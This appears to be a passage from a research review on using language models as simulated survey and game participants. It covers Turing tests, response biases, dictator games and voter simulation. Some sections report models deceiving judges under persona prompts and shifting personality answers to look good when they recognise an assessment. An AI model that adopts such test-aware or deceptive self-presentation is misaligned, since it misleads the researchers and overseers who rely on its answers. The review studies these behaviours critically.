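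Shared local knowledge seems to be only limited help in identifying the models. The San Diego students could ask about new slang or where to eat lunch on campus, and they identified the models more often than Prolific participants did. But they had an advantage with nearly every kind of question, so local knowledge cannot be the whole reason. Even with that advantage, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games.

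### Fooling a judge and matching people

A judge can fail to tell a model from a person because their text is indistinguishable, or because the judge overlooks differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two explanations. People and GPT-5 answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. A simple statistical model with twelve features, such as punctuation, typing errors and length, correctly identified whether an answer came from a person or GPT-5 92.5% of the time.

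The 1,920 human judges found it much harder. Their scores correspond to roughly 65% correct when picking out the AI's answer and 55% when picking out the person's. Many relied on answer length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from people in an earlier round but no longer distinguished GPT-5.

GPT-5 had no instructions to pass as human in this experiment, so the differences might disappear under a good persona prompt. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse Turing Bench*, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had correctly identified the human in 54.6% of the pairs, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.4% for GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. In games where the model was given a persona, accuracy was lower for the interrogators (39.9%) and Claude (59.0%), but about the same for GPTZero.

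The best automated judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training, but this would help them only if the writing differed from people's. The persona therefore hid the differences from human readers but did not remove them.

### One convincing speaker is not a sample

The test's main weakness for simulating a population is that each interrogator sees so few of a model's conversations. Each of Jones and Bergen's interrogators talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so none could notice that it played the same kind of introverted 19-year-old in all 254 games. The real people in the Prolific study were 39 on average, with a standard deviation of 12 years. A silicon sample made up of those 254 performances would misrepresent any opinion that varies with age or temperament.

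Like Mei and colleagues' typicality rule, the test can reward a model for lacking variety. In an invented example, interrogators ask only whether a witness would share a sum of money or keep it. Among people, 60% say share and 40% say keep, and interrogators believe sharing is the more human answer. A model that always says share beats the 40% who say keep. Against the other 60%, the answers are the same, so the interrogator guesses and the model wins half the time. Its win rate is 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), although its total variation distance from people is 0.4. A model that reproduced the human mixture exactly would win 50%.

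GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is weaker evidence that it behaves like people than it appears. If a model's conversations had exactly the same distribution as people's, interrogators would pick it as the human half the time in the long run, whatever they asked. A win rate well above half means that interrogators responded to a real difference and took it for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen recognize this problem and explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's own idea of a human. They add that real people vary in how human they seem, so an unusually convincing person would also win more than half the time.

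That defence is reasonable if the claim is that GPT-4.5 can resemble a person, but not if the claim is that simulated participants represent a population. People drawn at random from the same population win half their games against one another on average, so simulated participants who win 73% cannot be a representative sample of the people they beat.

LLaMa-3.1-405B passed as human in both the five-minute and the 15-minute games, but it scored only 28.4 on SimBench. These results do not conflict, because to pass it had to play one character who could hold a conversation, while on SimBench it had to predict how thousands of people divide over a question.

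The instructions differ too, because a model in a Turing test has to deceive the judge. Jones described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models". The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish test allowed it to dodge questions, forget details and shift its point of view. This behaviour may persuade a judge, but in a survey the same prompt would produce evasions and changes of mind at a rate that might not match people's.

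Passing counts against the strongest form of the memory objection. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, so a model could not pass by reciting the result of a published experiment. It had to maintain a plausible character for up to 15 minutes of unscripted questions. This is good evidence that such a model would suit studies that need one believable speaker, such as a chat partner who poses as another participant.

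The evidence that models can pass as human comes from typed conversations between strangers. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that an invented character differs from a copy of a real individual. These passes therefore do not show that a model could stand in for someone the judge knows.

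## Whether question wording shifts model answers as it shifts people's

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can change people's answers. A response bias is a regular shift in answers caused by a question's wording, order or setting. A faithful simulated participant would show the same shifts, and researchers who want to try out draft questions on language models rely on the models doing so.

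| Bias | Two versions of a question | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | "Is the weather good or bad?" / "Is the weather good?" | Call the weather good more often in the second version |
| Allow/forbid wording | "Should the city allow street musicians?" / "Should the city forbid street musicians?" | Say "no" to allowing something more readily than "yes" to forbidding it |
| Answer order | "Which matters more, lower taxes or better schools?" / the same with the answers reversed | Favour an answer slightly because of its place in the list |
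| Middle option | "Should the speed limit go up or down?" / the same with "stay as it is" added | Move to the middle option when they can |
| "Don't know" option | "Do you support the new trade treaty?" without / with "don't know" | Give an opinion they barely hold unless they can say "don't know" |
| Social desirability | "Did you vote?" on an anonymous form / from an interviewer | Claim to have voted more often to the interviewer |

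The weather example comes from *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence in people. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), answer-order effects in people are generally modest, and surveys more often show a preference for later answers than for earlier ones.

Language models share some of these biases with people, but not all of them. The clearest match is in social desirability.

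### Looking good on a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, with 100 statements answered on a five-point scale. People generally regard high scores as good on four of the traits and low scores as good on the fifth, neuroticism, which is the tendency towards worry and negative feelings.

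The researchers varied how many statements they put in each prompt and started a new session for every batch so that the model could not see earlier ones. A single statement about making friends could come from almost any conversation, but 20 such statements together look like a personality test. If a model answers differently when it can tell it is being assessed, its scores on the same statements should change with the size of the batch.

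| Trait | GPT-4, one statement per prompt | GPT-4, 20 per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move an average person past about 88% of the population.

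Two further tests support the idea that GPT-4 was reacting to the assessment. When asked where the statements came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time from only five statements. When the prompt said that this was a Big Five survey, GPT-4's scores shifted about as much with one statement as they did with five, so prompt length can't explain the whole effect.

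But recognising the test does not determine how far a model's answers shift. Going from one statement per prompt to ten shifted GPT-4's answers by 1.06 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, but Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.29.

Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models were just agreeing with flattering statements. They reversed every statement by adding a negation, so a model that agreed with everything would look worse. GPT-4's answers still shifted in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of about 1.2. Paraphrasing the statements or shuffling their order made little difference.

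The comparison with people is weaker than the title suggests, because Salecha and colleagues did not give people batches of different sizes. The human standard deviation is only a unit of measurement here, and we don't know whether people would shift by as much. The one-statement scores are also a doubtful baseline for an honest answer, because four of the five lie within about a third of a point of 3, the score a respondent would get by choosing the middle answer every time.

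Newer models also give different answers when researchers divide up a questionnaire. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item survey about work. In a smaller test with five of the models, splitting the survey into 12 prompts shifted some answers, by as much as 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers attribute the shifts to a loss of context between the parts. They do not report whether the answers became more or less flattering, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result.

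### When looking good is no longer possible

Salecha and colleagues gave the models no personas, so they measured how the assistant describes itself. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) wrote 50 personas with known Big Five scores and had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer as each one. They asked for honest answers in one prompt and asked the persona to make a really good impression in another.

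On ordinary rating scales, every model's answers shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The shifts were similar in size to those found when researchers ask people to fake their answers.

The researchers then put the same statements into pairs. The two statements in each pair covered different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. In an invented example, a respondent has to say whether "I keep my promises" or "I cheer people up" describes them better. Neither answer makes a clearly better impression, so a respondent has little to gain by faking. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant, although some models still faked to a noticeable degree.

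The paired version recovered the personas' intended scores somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The experiment shows that models can choose answers that look good when asked to, and that a questionnaire can make such faking less effective, but it did not measure how often models do this unprompted.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models personas based on American survey respondents and asked them ten questions about social and political issues. Without being prompted to, the models chose socially approved answers, such as more government help with health insurance, more often than real respondents did. Telling the models to be sincere did not systematically reduce this bias. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model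 as the respondent, reduced it reliably in two of the three models. Survey researchers also use indirect questions to reduce this bias in people.

This bias may not be social desirability. On every question with a clearly approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one. A model that leaned left but had no social desirability bias would produce the same result.

### Changes that affect people, and changes that do not

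In the broadest comparison with human response biases, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions (described in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 2026). The pairs covered five biases: acquiescence, allow/forbid wording, answer order, middle options and "don't know" options. No model matched people on all five, and some answers moved significantly in the opposite direction from people's.

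The researchers also made changes that have no effect on people, such as adding typing errors, and all the models reacted to them. This weakens the evidence from the cases where the models did match people. If a model's answers shift when a word is misspelled, a similar shift after a change from "allow" to "forbid" may have nothing to do with what the words mean. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the model responds to the biasing change but not to the harmless one.

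The nine models, from the Llama 2 series and OpenAI, are now several generations old. A later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025), found somewhat more resemblance to people. All the models it tested favoured the last answer in the list, to varying degrees, and this bias is also more common in people than favouring the first. Larger models were generally more stable, but paraphrasing a question still changed their answers.

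Changing how a question is presented can shift a model's answers in the same direction as people's but by a very different amount. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the answer scale for half of the simulated participants. This moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the modest effects that surveys find in people. The model's small size (3.5 billion parameters) may explain some of the difference.

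Showing the answers in random order may not solve the problem, because it can reveal that a model had little preference among the answers themselves. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes tests on questions from the American Community Survey, in which many models' answers moved towards an even spread once the order was random. Much of the apparent preference for particular answers had been a preference for their positions or labels. The review also points out that if the human survey used one fixed order, averaging a model's answers over many orders no longer simulates that survey.

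The order of the questions matters too. For *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Gemini answered a 36-item questionnaire as more than 1,100 Korean personas in September 2026. Randomizing the question order for each persona raised averages on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. Question order also affects people's answers, which pollsters have tested by asking half a sample about Bill Clinton before Al Gore and the other half about Gore first. But without the same experiment on Koreans, we can't tell whether Gemini's shift resembles theirs.

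### Agreeing, or just saying no

Braun tested acquiescence with five models and about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void, another whether it was valid, and a third whether the model disagreed that it was valid. Tjuatja and colleagues had tested this bias with 176 questions, adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which Braun considers ambiguous because it isn't always clear what a "yes" means.

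People who tend to agree would, for example, call more clauses valid when asked whether a clause is valid than when asked to choose between "valid" and "void". In English, all five models instead accepted the suggested answer less often in the yes/no version than when they saw both options. GPT-4o chose the second option (here, "void") for 37% of the texts when it saw both, but said "no" to the first option for 63% in the yes/no version. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

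The published counts do not support Braun's conclusion that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. In the two-option version, GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of the texts. Answering "no" when asked whether it disagreed meant the same thing, but it did so for only 43%. Braun reports an increase by comparing that 43% with how often GPT-4o had chosen the second option. The other four models also said "no" to the "disagree" question less often than their two-option answers implied.

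The models therefore rejected the suggested answer more often under both wordings, which looks like a tendency to disagree. They may also have chosen the first option too often in the two-option version because it came first. Neither explanation involves human-like acquiescence. The result may not apply to opinions, though, because questions about legal texts usually have a correct answer.

On the Lithuanian work survey, which does ask about attitudes, 29 of the 37 models agreed with statements more than people did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured agreement using statements both for and against the same thing, so that real opinions would cancel out. On average, the models were slightly above the human level, by 0.24 standard deviations. But they varied by more than that, from 0.54 below the human level for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

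These simulated employees answered on the same scale as the real ones, but their share of answers at the ends of the scale was 22 percentage points lower, and their share at the midpoint was 17 points higher. A middle option added to a question could therefore attract far more simulated participants than real ones.

### What a yes/no answer contains

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree about whether models lean toward "yes" or "no". Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Someone who says "yes" to "Do you approve?" should say "no" to "Do you oppose?" With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to both nearly every time. It scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), where 0 means no bias.

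A "no" can reflect a preference for the word, for its position on the page or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated the first two by swapping the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared:

bias with "yes" first = effect of the word + effect of the position

−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21

When "no" came first, the position effect changed sign and the bias fell to −0.49. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and found almost no preference for rejecting the proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored a particular word and position, so its bias has little in common with a person's disagreeableness.

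GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, showed the reverse. Its bias on yes/no questions was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative answer, whatever the question proposed. This was the study's closest result to acquiescence, and an ordinary yes/no test would not have detected it. Huang did not measure the same effects in people, but earlier work that Huang cites found that models give contradictory answers to such pairs of questions far more than people do.

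Reasoning before answering reduced the largest word and position effects but did not remove every bias. For GPT-5.6-Luna, its preference for the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested, but its yes/no bias hardly changed.

### Why one bias carries over and others do not

Salecha and colleagues changed what a model could infer about its situation, while Tjuatja and colleagues changed the form of the question. A model can learn the first study's bias from text, because people write a great deal about how to make a good impression. Post-training may strengthen it, since developers reward replies that are helpful, calm and considerate. Chapala and colleagues similarly suspect that training models not to express stereotypes pushes simulated participants towards approved answers.

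Many order and wording effects in people have causes that don't apply to language models. Survey researchers attribute these effects partly to limited memory and effort. Someone listening to a long list of answers over the telephone may remember only the last few, and a tired respondent may agree just to finish the interview. Others agree out of deference to the person asking. A model has the whole list in its prompt and doesn't get tired. When it favours the last answer, the cause is more likely a habit, learned in training, of preferring certain positions or labels.

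Tjuatja and colleagues' results partly fit this account. Models trained on human feedback reacted less to the changes that bias people and more to the ones that don't. It is less clear how post-training affects social desirability bias, because Salecha and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had both gone through post-training, yet Llama 2's answers shifted by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. Repeating the batch experiment on a base model and on the versions from each later stage of its training would test the explanation directly.

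Removing a model's response biases would not by itself make it a better simulated participant, because real survey data contain human biases. If half of a population holds a view but 60% say "yes" when an interviewer suggests it, a model that answers "yes" half the time is ten percentage points below the survey result it is supposed to reproduce. Huang avoided the problem of answer labels by having models state their decisions in their own words and using a second model to classify them. This gave consistent results, and it suits a researcher who wants to know a model's own judgment rather than simulate people's answers.

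## How models divide money in dictator games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. The game tests generosity through a decision about money instead of a survey answer, which requires no sacrifice. Many language models give away more than people do. Correcting their average gifts is easier than making them vary as people do, or respond as people do when the rules change.

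### What people give

In most bargaining, even a selfish person has reasons to be generous, because the other side might refuse a bad offer, take revenge later or return a favour. The dictator game removes these reasons, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. Economists therefore treat any gift as a sign of altruism or a sense of fairness. In the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse and leave both with nothing, people typically offer around 40%. Comparing how much people give in the two games gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear of refusal.

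The usual human baseline comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. People gave away about 28% of the money on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The remaining 42% gave other amounts, which works out to an average of about a third of the money.

A model that always gave half would have a total variation distance of 0.83 from these people's choices. A model that sometimes gave nothing and sometimes gave half would have a distance of at least 0.47, because it would never give the other amounts that some people gave.

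The baseline combines experiments with different rules. In some, the dictator can also take money from the other player. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, but found that people give less when they can take, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. A fair comparison therefore has to give models and people the same options.

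### Personas and gifts

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, were among the first to have a language model play the dictator game. They concluded that GPT-3.5 "replicates human tendencies towards fairness and cooperation", although it divided the money more fairly than people did. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people (figures quoted in Teo, 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*). GPT-3.5 therefore exaggerated the human tendency, much as GPT-4 did when it split the money equally in all of Mei and colleagues' sessions.

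Those early players had no persona. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) tested whether giving models a persona would help. Ma used GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families, running each model 10,000 times. Each run used a random persona with nine demographic traits, such as age, education and occupation, and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma also varied the temperature.

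The game varied too. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received an extra $10 to $100 to share. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In half of the versions, the dictator could also take some of the other player's money.

Most models' gifts clustered at zero and half the money, even across thousands of personas. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous spread, but its gifts still differed from people's. The comparison is inexact because Ma compared the models' gifts with Engel's overall distribution, not with gifts from people who had played the same versions of the game.

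Ma then used regressions to estimate how each trait and each feature of the game affected giving, and compared the direction of each effect with earlier human studies. An effect counted as a match if it was statistically significant and in the expected direction. A model could match at most 12 of the 14 factors, because temperature is a setting that only models have and human studies disagree about the effect of household income. The table groups those 12 factors and adds up the matches for all ten models.

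| Kind of factor | Factors | Matches with human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Friend, later meeting, option to take, size of the sum | 26 of 40 |
| Personality type | Four Myers-Briggs dimensions | 21 of 40 |
| Demographic traits | Age, education, gender, marriage | 11 of 40 |

Ma concludes that a persona alone is not enough to make a model behave like a person. The demographic results support this well, since no model reproduced the effect of age and only one reproduced the effect of marriage. Ma also calls the models' responses to changes in the situation inconsistent, which seems too harsh, since eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet later and seven gave less when they could take money.

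The differences between models follow no obvious pattern. Llama 3.1 405B matched human studies on ten factors, the 70-billion-parameter version on seven, the 8-billion version on eight, and GPT-4o on only two. A shortage of data may explain some of the smallest models' failures. Ma discarded runs in which a model miscalculated the payoffs, which left only 535 of 10,000 for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o had 9,561 usable runs, so a shortage of data does not explain its low score. Ma suggests that efforts to remove social bias from GPT-4o may also have removed real differences between groups of people.

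In a second set of runs, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with the given traits would do, rather than to act as that person. GPT-4o's matches rose from two to four and Llama 3.1 70B's from seven to ten, while Llama 3.1 405B's stayed at ten. The wording of the request can therefore change how human a model seems, as it did when Grief-Albert and colleagues compared emulation with estimation.

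### The same game in different words

A persona adds a lot of text to the prompt, which makes it hard to know what a model would do without one. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models. One version told the model that it had $10 and asked it to divide the money between itself and "a participant". They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the text a developer puts before the user's message).

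Most models tended to split the sum equally, and when they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception and more often kept the larger share. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to half in nearly every setting. Their consistency would be useful in an assistant, but it makes them poor substitutes for a varied population.

Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", although the two terms mean the same thing. It also became more generous as the amount to be divided increased, while people tend to become less generous. Short system prompts usually made little difference, but the long ones that DeepSeek and xAI wrote for their own chatbots made several models more generous.

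A researcher who used only one wording could therefore mistake a quirk of the prompt for a social preference. Averaging over ten neutral wordings reduces this risk, but the average is not necessarily humanlike. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because each model converted its own free-text answers into amounts.

### When the other player can refuse

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested whether models change their offers when the other player can refuse them. They adapted the instructions from Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum experiment with 916 villagers in northeast India. That experiment used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a 200,000-rupee sum and a dictator version of the game, and told the model that it had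 either no savings or 493 rupees. They ran each of ten models 150 times in every condition.

| Player | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more when the other player can refuse? | Effect of savings on ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | Yes, in other experiments | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes | Lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes | Very slightly lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No | Very slightly lower |
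| GPT-4o | 34% | No | Much lower |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except for the largest sum | Much lower |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No | Much lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes | Lower |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No | Much lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes | Very slightly lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No | Not lower |

The villagers offered 19% on average, far below the usual 40%. The sums were unusually large, and Andersen and colleagues had deliberately encouraged low offers by explaining that proposers would earn the most by offering as little as possible if responders cared only about money. GPT-4 offered only 23% here, compared with half in all of Mei and colleagues' sessions. It may have responded to these instructions much as people did, but the two studies differ in other ways and may have used different versions of GPT-4.

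GPT-4's average is close to the villagers', but GPT-4 and four other models gave more when the other player could not refuse than when they could. People do the reverse, and getting this backwards is a more serious fault in a simulation than getting the average wrong. In the following example, the human figures are typical averages and the models are invented.

| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Effect of the power to refuse |
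|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 40% | +12 points |
| Model A | 45% | 57% | +12 points |
| Model B | 30% | 26% | −4 points |

Model B's answers are closer to people's in both games. But a researcher who has human data only from the dictator game can subtract 17 points from Model A's answers and predict the ultimatum offers exactly. Correcting Model B in the same way means subtracting two points, which gives a predicted offer of 24%, 16 points too low. The researcher would also wrongly conclude from Model B that the power to refuse an offer makes people worse off. Experiments usually aim to measure the effect of a change, so a model that responds in the wrong direction fails at the main task, even if its average answer is close to people's. GPT-4 had a related problem in the 11–20 game, where its answers stayed the same after a rule change that affected people's answers.

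A model that offers no more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game may still understand the strategic difference, although Polachek and colleagues interpret this pattern as a lack of strategic understanding. A player who believes in equal shares, for example, would offer half in both games. That belief would not explain a lower offer in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, but the prompts might. The ultimatum prompt explained at length why a responder should accept any positive offer, while the dictator prompt contained only two sentences advising the player to offer the minimum. Some models may have followed the longer argument more closely. No human data exist for the dictator game with these instructions, so the evidence on what people do comes from other experiments.

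DeepSeek-R1 passed the test of strategy but behaved very differently from people. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. Its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without risking a refusal. This fits Teo's theory that models retrieve textbook solutions to famous games, while people reach different answers because their reasoning is limited. The theory fits the other models less well, because the textbook solution to the dictator game is to give nothing, and many models give half.

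Savings had no significant effect on the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when told they had 493 rupees. The drop was large for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5. The comparison is imperfect because the villagers had earned their money in an earlier task and the models only read a sentence about it.

The villagers also offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily in the same way, and they were tiny to begin with. Claude Opus 4.1's average offer almost exactly matched the villagers', but its offers rose and fell as the sum increased.

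Each prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this instruction at the end raised the ultimatum offers of seven models. The reminder seems to have made them more generous rather than better at matching people. Models that had offered almost nothing, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved closer to the human level, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had already offered more than people do, moved further from it.

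### Changing generosity inside the model

Besides changing the prompt, researchers can look for the internal activity that accompanies a model's generous choices and alter it directly. In *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (2025), Ma did this with Llama 3.1 8B. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Changing "male" to "female" in the persona moves the point, and the direction of that movement represents the change.

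Ma's method has three steps:

1. Measure the direction that goes with each trait or feature of the game.
2. Remove the part of each direction that overlaps with the others, so that gender, for example, does not also carry information about age.
3. Add a multiple of the remaining direction to the model's internal activity while it makes its decision.

Doing this substantially changed how the traits related to the amount given. In the version published as *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026), Ma cautions that controlling the model in this way does not make its behaviour human. A researcher could give the model a gender difference of any size, but would need human data to know which size is right.

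In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generosity in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Without a persona, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, almost as much as the 49.1% it gave when called "a generous decision maker". When called "selfish", it gave 22.1%.

They compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into many simpler features. They picked out 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that consistently differed between the two prompts. To test whether these features affected the gifts, they kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt.

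Giving differed by 27 percentage points between the two prompts. Replacing 328 features that are more active in reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 points, compared with 1.0 point for a similar number of features associated with quick judgments and 0.6 points for features chosen at random from the rest of the set. Many of the features made words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" or "equal" more likely.

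Zhang and colleagues then combined the features into one direction and applied it to games they had not used to find it. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Pushing the model toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 2.8%. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed. The same internal features affect several games, which is evidence against the idea that the model has simply memorised a separate answer for each. But the features came from comparing the words "generous" and "selfish", so the experiment does not show why the model gives nearly half when the prompt contains neither word.

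In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model along an altruism direction raised its average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. Steering it the opposite way had a weaker effect, and when that steering was strong enough, the model offered more again.

It is also unclear how much steering adds to a good prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.3 70B in four tasks. Steering often worked better than a basic persona prompt, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper measured altruism by whether the model accepted offers in the ultimatum game, which is a doubtful measure because a purely selfish player would also accept any positive offer.

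### Why models give what they give

Post-training could plausibly explain the high averages, since developers reward models for being considerate. The small gap between Llama's default and its "generous" persona fits this explanation, as does an "optimistic bias" that Ma cites from work by Capraro and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's predictions overstated people's altruism. If that bias is common, asking a model to predict people's gifts instead of playing the game would not remove the error. But post-trained chatbots are not always generous, as the results for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro show. Running a base model and its post-trained version through the same game would test the explanation more directly.

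Models also have nothing to lose, whereas a villager who gave away half of 20,000 rupees lost the equivalent of 800 hours' wages. Einwiller and colleagues had models divide litres of water and kilograms of rice, which a program cannot use. Having nothing at stake may explain why a model has no particular reason to keep the money, or why changing the amount has such erratic effects. It can't explain why average ultimatum offers ranged from 2% to 45% across the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' study, because none of them had anything at stake.

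Prompt wording strongly affects how much models give and probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. A model may well give half when asked neutrally to divide $10, but may give much less when told that the smallest gift will earn it the most. But the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' study gave different amounts after reading the same instructions, so the models themselves must also differ, presumably because of their training.

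None of these explanations accounts for the lack of variety, which would remain even if a model's average were correct. The average alone is easy to correct. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, a group with three selfish players for every one without a persona would give about 28% on average, the same as people. But their individual gifts might not be spread like people's, and the group might not offer more once the other player could refuse. One could test this with Manning and Horton's approach to the 11–20 game, by choosing the mixture that best fits people's gifts in the dictator game, then using it unchanged to predict their offers in the ultimatum game.

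## Whether simulated voters can reproduce public opinion and elections

Pollsters also need accurate results for the groups behind the national average, because their clients want to know about those groups too. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, so polling companies have a strong motive to look for substitutes. Gallup has been building simulated participants from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel.

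Researchers give simulated voters two tasks. One is to infer how a survey respondent voted from that person's party, age, education and other traits. The other is to forecast a future election. Forecasting is an out-of-sample test, and it also depends on who will turn out and how opinion has moved since the model's training ended, so a method that infers past votes well can still forecast badly.

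### Filling in the votes of known respondents

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2023. They turned the records of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, into written descriptions and had GPT-3 predict each person's vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) reports that 90% of the predictions were correct. *AI-generated survey data*, a page of research notes, gives a different measure, correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, and adds that the method failed for independents.

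That failure suggests that when a description includes the person's party, most of the accuracy comes from that detail. In a hypothetical electorate where 90% of voters have a party and 95% of those vote for its candidate, a rule that predicts party-line votes and tosses a coin for everyone else would be right 90.5% of the time, without any knowledge of how people think. It would do no better than chance for independents, whose votes pollsters most need help predicting.

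In a reply to this work, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political traits and asked how each felt about social and political groups. The average answers came close to those in the ANES, but the simulated answers varied far less than real ones. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

The relations between traits and feelings were also unreliable. Political scientists usually study such relations with regressions, which can estimate how much warmer older people feel towards the police than younger people with the same income and party. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the estimates from Bisbee and colleagues' simulated data were wrong, and some had the wrong sign. A researcher could get the national average right and still conclude that age has the opposite of its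 real effect.

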